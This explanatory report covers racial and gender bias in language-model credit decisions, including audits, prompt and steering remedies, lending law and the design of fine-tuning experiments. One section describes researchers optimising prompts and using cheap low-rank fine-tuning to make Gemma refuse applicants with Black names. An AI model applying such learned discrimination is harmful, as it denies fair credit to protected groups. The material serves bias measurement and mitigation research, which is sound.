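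GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical applications, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much, and by about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much. For applicants with a score of about 654, one standard deviation below the mean, the gaps grew to 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. An audit with a single creditworthy applicant, like Chupilkin's, would not detect larger gaps at lower credit scores.

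Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All seven recommended higher rates for Black applicants, with average gaps of 7 to 47 basis points. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74 per cent of the prompts about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white applicants, so its gap is calculated from slightly different sets of loans for the two groups.

When the applicant's race was suggested by a name instead of stated, the gaps fell to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest. When the only clue was a city, the interest gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not significant. The applications were otherwise identical, so other differences between them cannot explain these gaps, but a name or a city may also suggest something about wealth.

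Differences in risk do not appear to explain the higher interest rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended for Black borrowers. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans with known outcomes, Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment, though this estimate is fairly imprecise. After controls for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value, the model recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when the prompt disclosed their race. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was about 6 basis points and not statistically significant.

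Results for a commercial model can change over time. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment three months later, the gaps had risen to 13.5 percentage points and 44 basis points. A developer who measured a base model in April and its fine-tuned version in July could mistake such a change for an effect of fine-tuning.

Cook and Kazinnik tested five open-weight models. They simulated 197 mortgage applications and asked each model for an interest rate. A short prompt gave only race and credit score, while a detailed one added age, income, debts and loan size. They also replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1 per cent of students are Black. The table shows rate differences in basis points, and positive numbers mean that Black applicants, or those from Howard, would pay a higher rate.

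| Model | Short prompt, race stated | Detailed prompt, race stated | Detailed prompt, university only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Adding financial details cut the gap by more than 90 per cent for the smaller Llama model, more than doubled it for the larger one and reversed it for Command R, so one prompt is not enough to establish how biased a model is. The last column does not isolate race, because the two universities also differ in region and religion (nearly all of Brigham Young's students are Mormon).

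Even the direction of the measured bias can depend on the question. With the short prompt, Mistral gave Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving them, so an audit of approvals alone would have found bias in their favour.

Cook and Kazinnik compare their gaps with real mortgage lending, where an earlier study found a difference of 6.5 basis points after controlling for similar variables. Four of the five models showed a larger gap when given the detailed prompt with race stated. In that limited sense, these models amplified a historical disparity without any financial fine-tuning. A finance-tuned model with a larger gap than past lending may therefore have inherited that gap from its base model.

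Chupilkin's 2026 audit found a difference in the opposite direction, with higher average ratings for Black applicants. The newer models may have been trained differently, but the task and prompt also differed. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work in which the direction reversed between older and newer models. The race results from 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to how a current base model would treat Black applicants, and an even poorer guide to how it would treat women.

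### Instructing a model to be unbiased

A lender that finds a gap can first try changing the prompt, which is the cheapest remedy. Bowen and colleagues reran all 6,000 prompts with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" added before each question. In another version, they told the model to comply with fair lending law.

| Instruction | Gap in approvals, percentage points | Gap in interest, basis points | Change in white applicants' rate | Change in Black applicants' rate |
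|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 35 | | |
| Use no bias | about 0 | 14 | −10.7 | −32.1 |
| Comply with the law | 2.4 | 25 | +17.9 | +7.5 |

The plain instruction eliminated the approval gap and about 60 per cent of the interest gap, and everyone's average rate fell. The legal wording also narrowed both gaps, but it raised rates for both groups, so Black applicants paid more than they would have without the instruction.

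Cherepanova and colleagues' fairness instruction similarly reduced the gender gap on German Credit, which suggests that the method isn't limited to race. But Cook and Kazinnik warn that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. In their own tests, a few words in the prompt could shift a gap in either direction. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones when told it was a white loan officer, and 37 less when told it was a Black one.

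*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* describes a more deliberate attempt to bring out a hidden bias. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instructions to Gemma-3-12B, trying to lower approvals for Black names while keeping those for white names steady. The best instructions from each of the four attempts produced approval gaps of 27.6, 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points on new applications. None asked for racial discrimination, but the two with the largest gaps told Gemma to consider the applicant's name, while the other two did not mention it. The largest gap is therefore less alarming than it looks, though a lender could plausibly write vague instructions about "fit" that have a similar but smaller effect.

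Fine-tuning could also make a fairness instruction less effective. In FinTrust, an explicit instruction about privacy hardly changed the answers of the finance-tuned models. A lender that relies on a fairness instruction in the prompt would need to test that instruction again after fine-tuning.

### What researchers changed inside the models

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. With an open model, researchers can record a layer's numbers for two versions of an application and subtract one list from the other. The difference shows whether that layer still represents the two applicants differently, even if the model's final answers agree.

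Cook and Kazinnik did this with pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. They extracted one direction in the representations from the differences and took it to represent race. Mistral showed strong traces of race in the last few layers for both approvals and interest rates, and also in very early layers for interest rates. The names of the two universities aligned with the same direction, which supports the idea that the model used them as a proxy for race.

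They then added a multiple of this direction to the representations as the model ran, without changing its weights. In the detailed prompt with race stated, the average absolute gap fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points for Mistral and from 32.4 to 9.5 for the larger Llama model, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 for the smaller one. Across all the tests, the average reduction was about a third.

These results show that the direction somewhat influences the decisions, but the method has practical drawbacks. Cook and Kazinnik chose the correction strength that gave the smallest gap, apparently on the same applications, which probably makes the correction look more effective than it is. They also applied the correction to only one racial group at a time, so a lender would have to know or guess each applicant's race. In one demonstration, they closed the gap by raising white applicants' rates to match those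 of Black applicants.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found no significant racial gap in Gemma's decisions. The model approved 27.27 per cent of applications under white names and 27.13 per cent under Black names. However, the average difference between its internal representations of the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. At its largest, the difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the whole representation.

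To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the representations of 32 applications that Gemma had approved under white names. In some middle layers, adding it at 40 times its natural size turned almost all the approvals into refusals. When they took the difference from one of the last layers and added it in a middle layer, 10 times its natural size was enough to turn all 32 into refusals. Adding the opposite difference to approved applications under Black names had little effect.

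A push 40 times as large as the one a name produces is far outside the model's normal operation and could simply disrupt it. But a push of the same size in the opposite direction had no effect, which counts against that explanation. So does a control with two names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. However, the difference between those two names was also much smaller to begin with, and a random push of equal size would have been a stricter comparison.

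The effect also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering mostly flipped approvals for applicants with Black names, while Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers. These experiments are decent evidence that a model can retain information about race that could affect its decisions but normally doesn't. They do not show that this information amounts to a prejudice against one group, and neither study looked for similar information about gender.

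### Why equal answers may not survive fine-tuning

A simplified model with two internal numbers shows how a hidden difference can become visible. Suppose the first number describes an applicant's finances and the second encodes gender. The same application gives (2, 1) for a man and (2, −1) for a woman. If the model's final step gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, both applicants score

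1 × 2 + 0 × (±1) = 2

Swapping the applicant's gender doesn't change the score, although the model distinguishes perfectly between men and women. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on gender from 0 to 0.3. The man's score becomes 2.3 and the woman's 1.7, so a lender with a cut-off at 2 would approve only the man. Fine-tuning has changed how the model uses gender, but the applicants' finances and the model's internal representation of gender are the same as before.

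*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* produced this kind of change on purpose, using low-rank adaptation to add 5,888 trainable numbers to a single layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training, which cost less than a dollar, used 500 pairs of applications. It pushed approvals for Black names towards zero and penalised any change for white names. In applications with new names and finances, the tuned model approved far fewer people with Black names.

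This shows that a model that gives equal answers can acquire a large gap after very little fine-tuning. Ordinary financial training may not have the same effect, because the researchers rewarded the model for discriminating. Training on approval records that favoured men would also reward discrimination. Training on news or on questions about company reports would not, though it could still shift the relevant weights by accident.

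The experiment also doesn't establish that the hidden difference made the tuning easier. A model has to distinguish between names to read them at all, and training might have created the gap almost as quickly in a model with a weaker internal difference. Researchers could test this by giving the same training to several models whose hidden differences vary in size. Either way, a lender can't be certain that the result of a swap test on the base model still holds after fine-tuning, so it has to rerun the test after every round of training.

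## What lending law counts as discrimination and which data a tester may use

In US law, a lender that refuses a woman credit because she is a woman commits disparate treatment. A neutral rule applied to everybody has a disparate impact if it turns away more women than men without good reason. A counterfactual swap tests for disparate treatment because it changes only the applicant's gender. A claim of disparate impact starts from a gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women.

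A model that gives lower scores to part-time workers can pass a swap test and still approve far fewer women than men. Whether the lender is then breaking the law depends on where it operates, what the loan is for and, in the United States, a federal rule that changed in July 2026.

### What a US credit model may not consider

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against credit applicants on the basis of sex. A federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the detailed requirements in Regulation B. One provision, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), prohibits lenders from considering sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation but did not change that provision. Under the official commentary, age is the only protected characteristic that a lender may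 use as a variable in a credit scoring system.

Many of the experiments on language models put the applicant's sex in the prompt. A US lender could not do this in a real credit decision. It also could not add gender to the model to correct an overestimate of women's risk, which Coots and colleagues did in their analysis. But gender can still reach a language model through a first name, a title such as "Ms." or a phrase like "my husband and I". Swapping names or titles is therefore a more realistic test for a US lender than swapping the words "male" and "female". The two tests may give very different results. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, the racial gap was much smaller when a name replaced the stated race.

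Suppose a model approves John's application and refuses Joan's, although the two applications differ only in the name. The CFPB writes that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment, and Joan's lawyer could argue that the model directly considered her sex. The lender might reply that nobody intended the model to react to names. Commenters asked the agency to clarify what evidence is enough to prove discrimination, but it left that question to the courts.

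### The end of the federal effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group disproportionately, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another practice could reasonably meet that need equally well with less disparity.

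A gap in approval rates was therefore never enough by itself to establish discrimination. Under the rest of the test, a lender using the gradient-boosting model trained on biased labels from the Taiwan credit-card data would probably have struggled to defend its gender gap, because the other model trained on that data was more accurate and had a smaller gap.

In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without changes on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

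Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use part-time work as a proxy for being a woman without anyone intending it, so the new wording probably does not cover this. A lender that discovered the proxy in a test and kept using the model would be in a less certain position, because a court might treat its knowledge of the effect as evidence of intention, even though the two are not the same.

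Opponents told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims are especially important for AI models, where intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The agency replied that such claims could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit. It also argued that the Act's wording settles the matter regardless of the policy consequences.

That argument about wording relies largely on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing law prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The Court read this phrase as referring to consequences, and the credit law has no similar phrase.

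But the Court also found that a second section of the housing law, on property transactions, covers disparate impact, though it has no such phrase either. This is probably the most awkward point for the CFPB. The agency answers that the second section exempts appraisers, which would be pointless if the housing law covered only disparate treatment, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives the report little weight because the credit law itself does not say this.

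Courts, rather than the agency, have the final say on what the credit law means, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Two others have found that it does, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

They may soon have to decide, because the civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

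The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rules, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) opposed the proposal in a February 2026 comment. Dropping those rules would not undo the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender can still face a claim over a neutral model that disadvantages women. A credit-card issuer with the same model would have a much stronger defence under federal law.

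### State law and the Earnest settlement

States can still pursue lenders over unequal effects. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

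One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate among people who had attended the applicant's college. Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives* describes the allegation that this variable led to unequal approval rates and loan terms. Applicants from the same college would have the same value whatever their race, so a counterfactual swap that changed only an applicant's race would not have revealed the problem.

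The case did not concern gender, and the settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. But a model could disadvantage women in the same way if it used the average default rate for an occupation in which most workers are women. The settlement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models for disparate impact every year (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). Massachusetts relied on both federal fair lending law and its own consumer protection law, so a similar case today would depend more on the state's law.

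States treat disparate impact differently. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that took effect on 15 December 2025, and its discrimination law covers lenders, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*. Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, prohibits intentional discrimination, and the law firm Orrick notes that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove a violation. A lender that operates nationally may therefore still need to measure gaps in approval rates, whatever the CFPB requires.

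### The European Union and Britain

In the European Union, Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of men and women in access to services. It prohibits direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. A lender can justify such a practice if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. Both swap tests and gaps in approval rates are therefore relevant to European lenders.

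The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their training and test data for possible bias. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender would need to check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

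Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A lender does not need this exception to record a person's sex, only an ordinary legal basis, because European data protection law does not class sex as specially protected data.

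In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also prohibits businesses that provide services from discriminating by sex, directly or indirectly. A lender can defend a neutral practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither the Equality Act nor the EU directive has a general ban on asking applicants their sex.

### When a US lender may ask an applicant's sex

American lenders generally cannot ask. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits questions about an applicant's sex, with several exceptions.

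| Type of credit | May the lender ask? |
|---|---|
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | No, except for a self-test; the form may offer an optional title |
| Mortgage to buy or refinance the applicant's main home | The lender must ask, but the applicant may decline |
| Small-business loans by lenders covered by the data rule | The lender must ask about the main owners, with compliance due from 2028 |

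Mortgage data on applicants' sex also have gaps. If an applicant declines to answer, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to record the person's sex as far as possible "on the basis of visual observation or surname", but a surname rarely reveals sex in the United States. If someone applies online without video and leaves the question blank, the lender doesn't have to ask again. Missing answers may therefore be most common in online lending, where automated decisions are also more likely.

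The small-business data will arrive later and contain less than originally planned. The CFPB set 1 January 2028 as the compliance date. Lenders will no longer have to report prices or reasons for refusal, according to the agency's summary of the recent changes, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Researchers could use the data to look for differences in approval, but not to check whether women who received loans paid more for them.

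### Self-tests and what they protect

A lender may fear that testing its own model will produce evidence for a lawsuit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, neither a government agency nor an applicant can use the results of a qualifying voluntary self-test to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A test qualifies only if the lender designed it specifically to check compliance with the Act and corrects any violation that the results show more likely than not occurred.

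The test also has to produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files. One example in the regulation is sending in fictitious applicants, with or without matched pairs. A counterfactual swap on invented applications is close to this, so it would probably qualify. It is less clear whether swapping the name in a copy of a real application would qualify, because the model's second decision is new but most of the information comes from an existing file.

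Statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify for this protection. A lender that calculates its approval rates for men and women may have to hand over the results, while one that runs a swap test may not have to. The protection also does not cover lawsuits brought only under state law, which is now the more likely route for claims about unequal effects outside mortgages.

A lender loses the protection if it voluntarily publishes any part of the results. This may be one reason public evidence on gender and credit models comes mostly from old datasets and simulations.

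The self-test exception also lets a lender ask real applicants their sex. The lender has to tell them that answering is optional, that the purpose is to monitor compliance, and that the law prohibits discrimination based on the answer. If it plans to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname, it must disclose that. People who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, so the results could still be unrepresentative.

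The lender may use the answers only for the test. Adding them to the records used to fine-tune a credit model would probably break this rule, even if the lender wanted to reduce a gap. The CFPB has warned that changing a model to balance outcomes between groups can be unequal treatment. That makes some technical remedies legally risky, including a training penalty that compares the model's predictions for men and women.

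### How inferred gender shrinks a measured gap

If a lender has no record of applicants' sex, a tester can try to infer it from first names, as Coots and colleagues did for personal loans. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may use this kind of statistical inference to check their compliance. The agency declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, so lenders have no explicit assurance that the practice is legally safe.

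Inferring gender from names also introduces error. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a loan, and the lender approves 70 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a program guesses gender from first names and gets 10 per cent of each group wrong, regardless of whether the lender approved them, the measured gap shrinks to about 6.7 points.

| | Inferred men | Inferred women |
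|---|---|---|
| Actual men | 720 | 80 |
| Actual women | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 740 | 260 |
| Approved | 504 + 12 = 516 | 56 + 108 = 164 |
| Approval rate | 69.7 per cent | 63.1 per cent |

The measured gap is 6.7 points, a third smaller than the true one. Most of the shortfall comes from the 80 men whom the program labels as women. They make up almost a third of the inferred women and pull that group's approval rate towards the men's. With 500 men and 500 women and the same error rate, the measured gap would be 8 points. Inferring sex from names therefore understates the gap more when one sex is much rarer among the applicants.

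In general, if the errors are unrelated to approval among men and among women,

measured gap = true gap × (m + w − 1)

where m is the share of inferred men who really are men and w is the share of inferred women who really are women. Here m is 720/740, or 0.973, and w is 180/260, or 0.692, so the measured gap is 0.665 of the true one. If the tester knows these shares, dividing the measured gap by 0.665 recovers the 10 points. But the division also makes the margin of error about one and a half times as large. To regain the lost precision, the tester would need more than twice as many applicants.

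The formula fails if the errors are related to approval. Suppose a lender approves 350 of 500 men and 350 of 500 women, so there is no gap. The program doesn't recognise the names of 50 of the women, who may be recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the lender approves only 15 of them. If the program labels all 50 as men and makes no other mistakes, the approval rate is 365/550, or 66.4 per cent, for inferred men and 335/450, or 74.4 per cent, for inferred women, so the lender appears to favour women by 8 percentage points.

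If Coots and colleagues' errors in inferring gender were unrelated to returns, they probably somewhat underestimated the difference between the returns on women's and men's loans, which would make their evidence that women overpaid conservative.

A swap test on invented applicants avoids the problem, because the tester chooses each applicant's gender. Errors in inferring gender also matter less when a tester compares a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same people. If the true gap rose from 4 points to 10 in the example with 800 men and 200 women, the measured gap would rise from 2.7 to 6.7. The tester would underestimate the increase in points but would still find that the gap had grown by a factor of 2.5.

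## How to test whether fine-tuning changes gender disparity in a credit task

Researchers could test whether fine-tuning changes how a model treats women by tuning copies of one base model on different data and giving every copy the same loan applications. They would have to separate the effect of financial content from the effect of further training in general, and prejudice in the data from real differences in repayment. They would also need many more applicants than most existing studies had.

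### One base model and several tuned copies

OLMo 3 would be a good base model because its developers published its training data as well as its weights. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compared the base version of OLMo 3 with the versions saved after each later stage of training. Each version wrote stories about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the profile left out gender, every later stage raised the odds that the model made the person a woman. The supervised fine-tuning data had a 7.7 per cent surplus of female words, which was too small to explain the change. Counting gendered words in financial training data therefore can't replace testing the tuned model.

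A credit experiment could use the following copies.

| Copy | Training data | Compare with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | | |
| Control | Non-financial text or instructions | Base model | Further training of any kind |
| Financial text | News and company filings | Control tuned on text | Financial content |
| Financial instructions | Questions and answers about finance | Control tuned on instructions | Financial tasks |
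| Records with gender | Past borrowers and their outcomes | Base model | Tuning on credit records as a whole |
| Records without gender | The same records, with gender deleted | Records with gender | Access to stated gender |
| Planted bias | The records with gender, after changing some of the women's labels | Records with gender | Prejudice in the labels |

Azime and colleagues base their claim about models tuned on financial datasets on FinMA, which corresponds to the copy tuned on financial instructions. All the copies should train on the same amount of text with the same method and settings. Otherwise, two copies might differ only because one trained for longer.

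### Planting a known bias in the labels

Researchers can't use real loan records alone to measure how much prejudice a model has copied, because nobody knows how much prejudice the records contain. They can instead add a known amount. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a simple method, which changes some correct positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative and leaves all other labels the same.

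In the Taiwan credit-card records, 79.2 per cent of women and 75.8 per cent of men paid. Changing some of the women's "paid" labels to "defaulted" would lower the women's recorded repayment rate.

| Share of women's "paid" labels changed | Women labelled "paid" | Men's rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | −3.4 points |
| 10% | 71.3% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 63.4% | 12.4 points |
| 40% | 47.5% | 28.3 points |

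The share of the planted bias that reaches the model is

(gap of the planted copy − gap of the unplanted copy) / (gap in the changed labels − gap in the original labels)

A value of 1 means the model reproduced all of the planted bias, and a value above 1 means it amplified the bias. Suppose the copy tuned on the original records has a gap of −3 points in its average scores, and the copy tuned on the 20 per cent version has a gap of 11 points. The share is (11 + 3) / (12.4 + 3.4), or 0.89, so the model reproduced most of the planted bias without amplifying it.

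Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used a similar method on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models to predict the changed scores from the application documents. For a model that learns these scores perfectly, they proved that

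male advantage = male advantage without planted bias + 2b × R

The male advantage is how much the predicted score rises when the same application presents its author as a man instead of a woman. R is the resulting rise in the probability that the author is a man, as judged from the model's inputs. In the study's data, R was 0.912. Without planted bias, the male advantage was −0.67 points on a scale from 4 to 20, so the model slightly favoured women. With b = 1, the planted bias added 1.82 points, so the formula gives a male advantage of about 1.15. An experiment that didn't compare this result with a copy without planted bias would understate the effect of the planted bias by more than a third.

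When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, a model could still distinguish men from women with an area under the curve of 0.81. It would therefore be worth tuning one more copy on the planted labels without gender, to measure how much of the bias the model learns through proxies.

The amount of planted bias also matters. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, split pictures into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, and varied how closely the groups matched the labels. On their simpler dataset, amplification was zero when the groups and labels were unrelated or matched perfectly, and positive in between. A study that planted only one level of bias could easily miss the level at which amplification peaks.

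Hall and colleagues also found heavy bias amplification early in training when a picture's group was easier to recognise than its correct label. The same could happen with credit data, because an application can state gender in one word while creditworthiness is hard to judge. Their results come from images and may not hold for credit decisions, but they are a reason to test copies of the model saved at several points during fine-tuning.

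Changing labels at random is cruder than real prejudice, which might fall mainly on married women or women with short credit histories. A second version of the experiment could change labels only within such a group. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) tests models against both the corrupted labels and the clean ones. In the credit experiment, comparing a copy's decisions with the corrupted labels would measure how well it imitates the prejudiced lender, and comparing them with the clean labels would measure how many creditworthy women it refuses.

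### Measuring scores as well as decisions

Researchers should record a score for each applicant before turning it into a decision. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) puts the question in multiple-choice form and computes

score = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

where A and B are the two permitted answers. It then swaps the order of the answers and averages the two scores, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position.

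A model's decisions alone can be a very misleading guide to how well it ranks people. In that study, the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. It ranked them well, with an area under the curve of 0.81, but only 38 per cent of its answers were right because the cut-off of 0.5 suited its scores badly. The instruction-tuned version ranked people only slightly better, at 0.85, yet got 62 per cent right. Fine-tuning could similarly change a gender gap at a fixed cut-off by shifting the model's scores, even if its ranking of people barely changed.

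For this reason, the experiment should also compare the copies at equal overall approval rates. Each copy gets its own cut-off, set on separate data so that it approves, say, 80 per cent of applicants. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to predict who was employed, then ran it again with less precise, 8-bit arithmetic. The share of people it selected rose from 45 to 54 per cent, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. When both versions selected the same number of people, the gap was 5.7 points in one and 5.4 in the other, so most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people.

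It is safer to run every copy with the same numerical precision and software, because the effect of a difference in either could be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning. In the same study, switching a smaller model to 8-bit arithmetic changed 2.6 per cent of its decisions on mortgage applications.

The results also need to include accuracy, the area under the curve and the share of applicants who get the most common answer, because a model that gives almost everyone the same answer, such as approval, can show only a tiny gender gap. In Zhang and Chu's study, 45 per cent of the 75,763 people were employed, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the smaller model classified only about 71 of the 75,763 as employed.

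### Calibration by gender

Checking calibration by gender tests whether a model's repayment scores are too high or too low for women, which a gap in approval rates can't show. Suppose a model gives 500 men and 500 women a repayment score of about 0.80, and 400 of the men and 430 of the women repay. The score is accurate for the men but too low for the women, 86 per cent of whom repaid.

To use the whole range of scores, researchers can fit

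log-odds of repayment = a + b × log-odds of score + c × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. A positive c means that women repay more often than men with the same score. If c is 0.1 for the control and 0.4 for the copy tuned on financial instructions, financial tuning has made the model underrate women more. The terms a and b absorb errors that affect everyone. That is useful here because *Evaluating language models as risk scores* found that instruction tuning generally made multiple-choice scores less well calibrated overall.

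A model can be well calibrated by gender and still be influenced by gender. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the audit of emergency-room triage, DeepSeek-V3.1 was well calibrated, with a gap of 0.013 in hospital admission rates between genders. But when swapping a patient's gender and name changed the model's rating, the woman got the less urgent rating more than twice as often as the man.

When men and women repay at different rates, a model generally cannot equalise both calibration and error rates between them. A copy that learned the Taiwan records well might improve on calibration and get worse on the equal opportunity difference, so the researchers should decide beforehand which measure they will use to judge the result. For claims about harm to creditworthy women, the equal opportunity difference at a matched approval rate seems the best choice, with calibration as the main check on it.

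Both measures need repayment labels, not approval labels.

### Swaps, with a check for noise

For the counterfactual swap, researchers should report the change in score and the number of decisions that change in each direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8 per cent of pairs, but the changes nearly cancelled out. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12 per cent. If each change is counted as either for or against women, DeepSeek put women at a net disadvantage of about 4.4 percentage points, while Nemotron slightly favoured them.

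A model can give different answers to the same case. The auditors gave Gemini-3-Flash the same 500 cases twice, and 0.4 per cent of its answers changed even at a temperature of zero. A credit experiment should repeat this check for every copy of the model, because fine-tuning could make its answers more or less consistent.

### How many applicants the test needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. With equal groups, the number of creditworthy applicants in each is

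n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance for men + variance for women) / (gap)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. If a model approves about 80 per cent of creditworthy people, each variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points, the test needs

n = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,004

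creditworthy men and as many creditworthy women. If 80 per cent of applicants would repay, that means about 1,250 applicants of each sex.

By the same formula, a German Credit test set of 200 people could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. Adding men to a test with few women helps less and less. Even with an unlimited number of men, reliably detecting a 5-point gap would require about 500 creditworthy women. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures sample size by the minimum needed from each group rather than the total.

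These figures are for measuring the gap in one model. The experiment measures how much the gap differs between two copies that judge the same people, so the sample size it needs depends on how often the copies disagree. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 630 people in each group if the copies disagree on 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and about 1,900 if they disagree on 30 per cent. A small pilot can estimate the rate of disagreement.

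Failing to find a change is not evidence that there was none. To conclude that fine-tuning made no important difference, researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it.

### Training runs, prompts and multiple comparisons

Two runs of the same fine-tuning can produce different gender gaps because the data are presented in a different order or the new weights start from different random values. Testing more applicants can't correct for this variation.

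If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three to five runs of each version should be enough to detect a 5-point difference between versions. If it is 5 points, each version would need about 16 runs. Hall and colleagues ran their image experiments 20 times. With three levels of planted bias and two controls, the design in the table above requires nine tuned versions, or 45 training runs at five per version. Li and colleagues paid about $8 per run to tune small models, so 45 similar runs would cost less than $400.

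Every copy of the model should answer several wordings of the question in several formats, including at least one that did not appear in its training. Researchers should publish the results for each combination as well as the average. Extra prompts do not add applicants, so researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole applicants, keeping all the answers about one person together. They should also resample the training runs.

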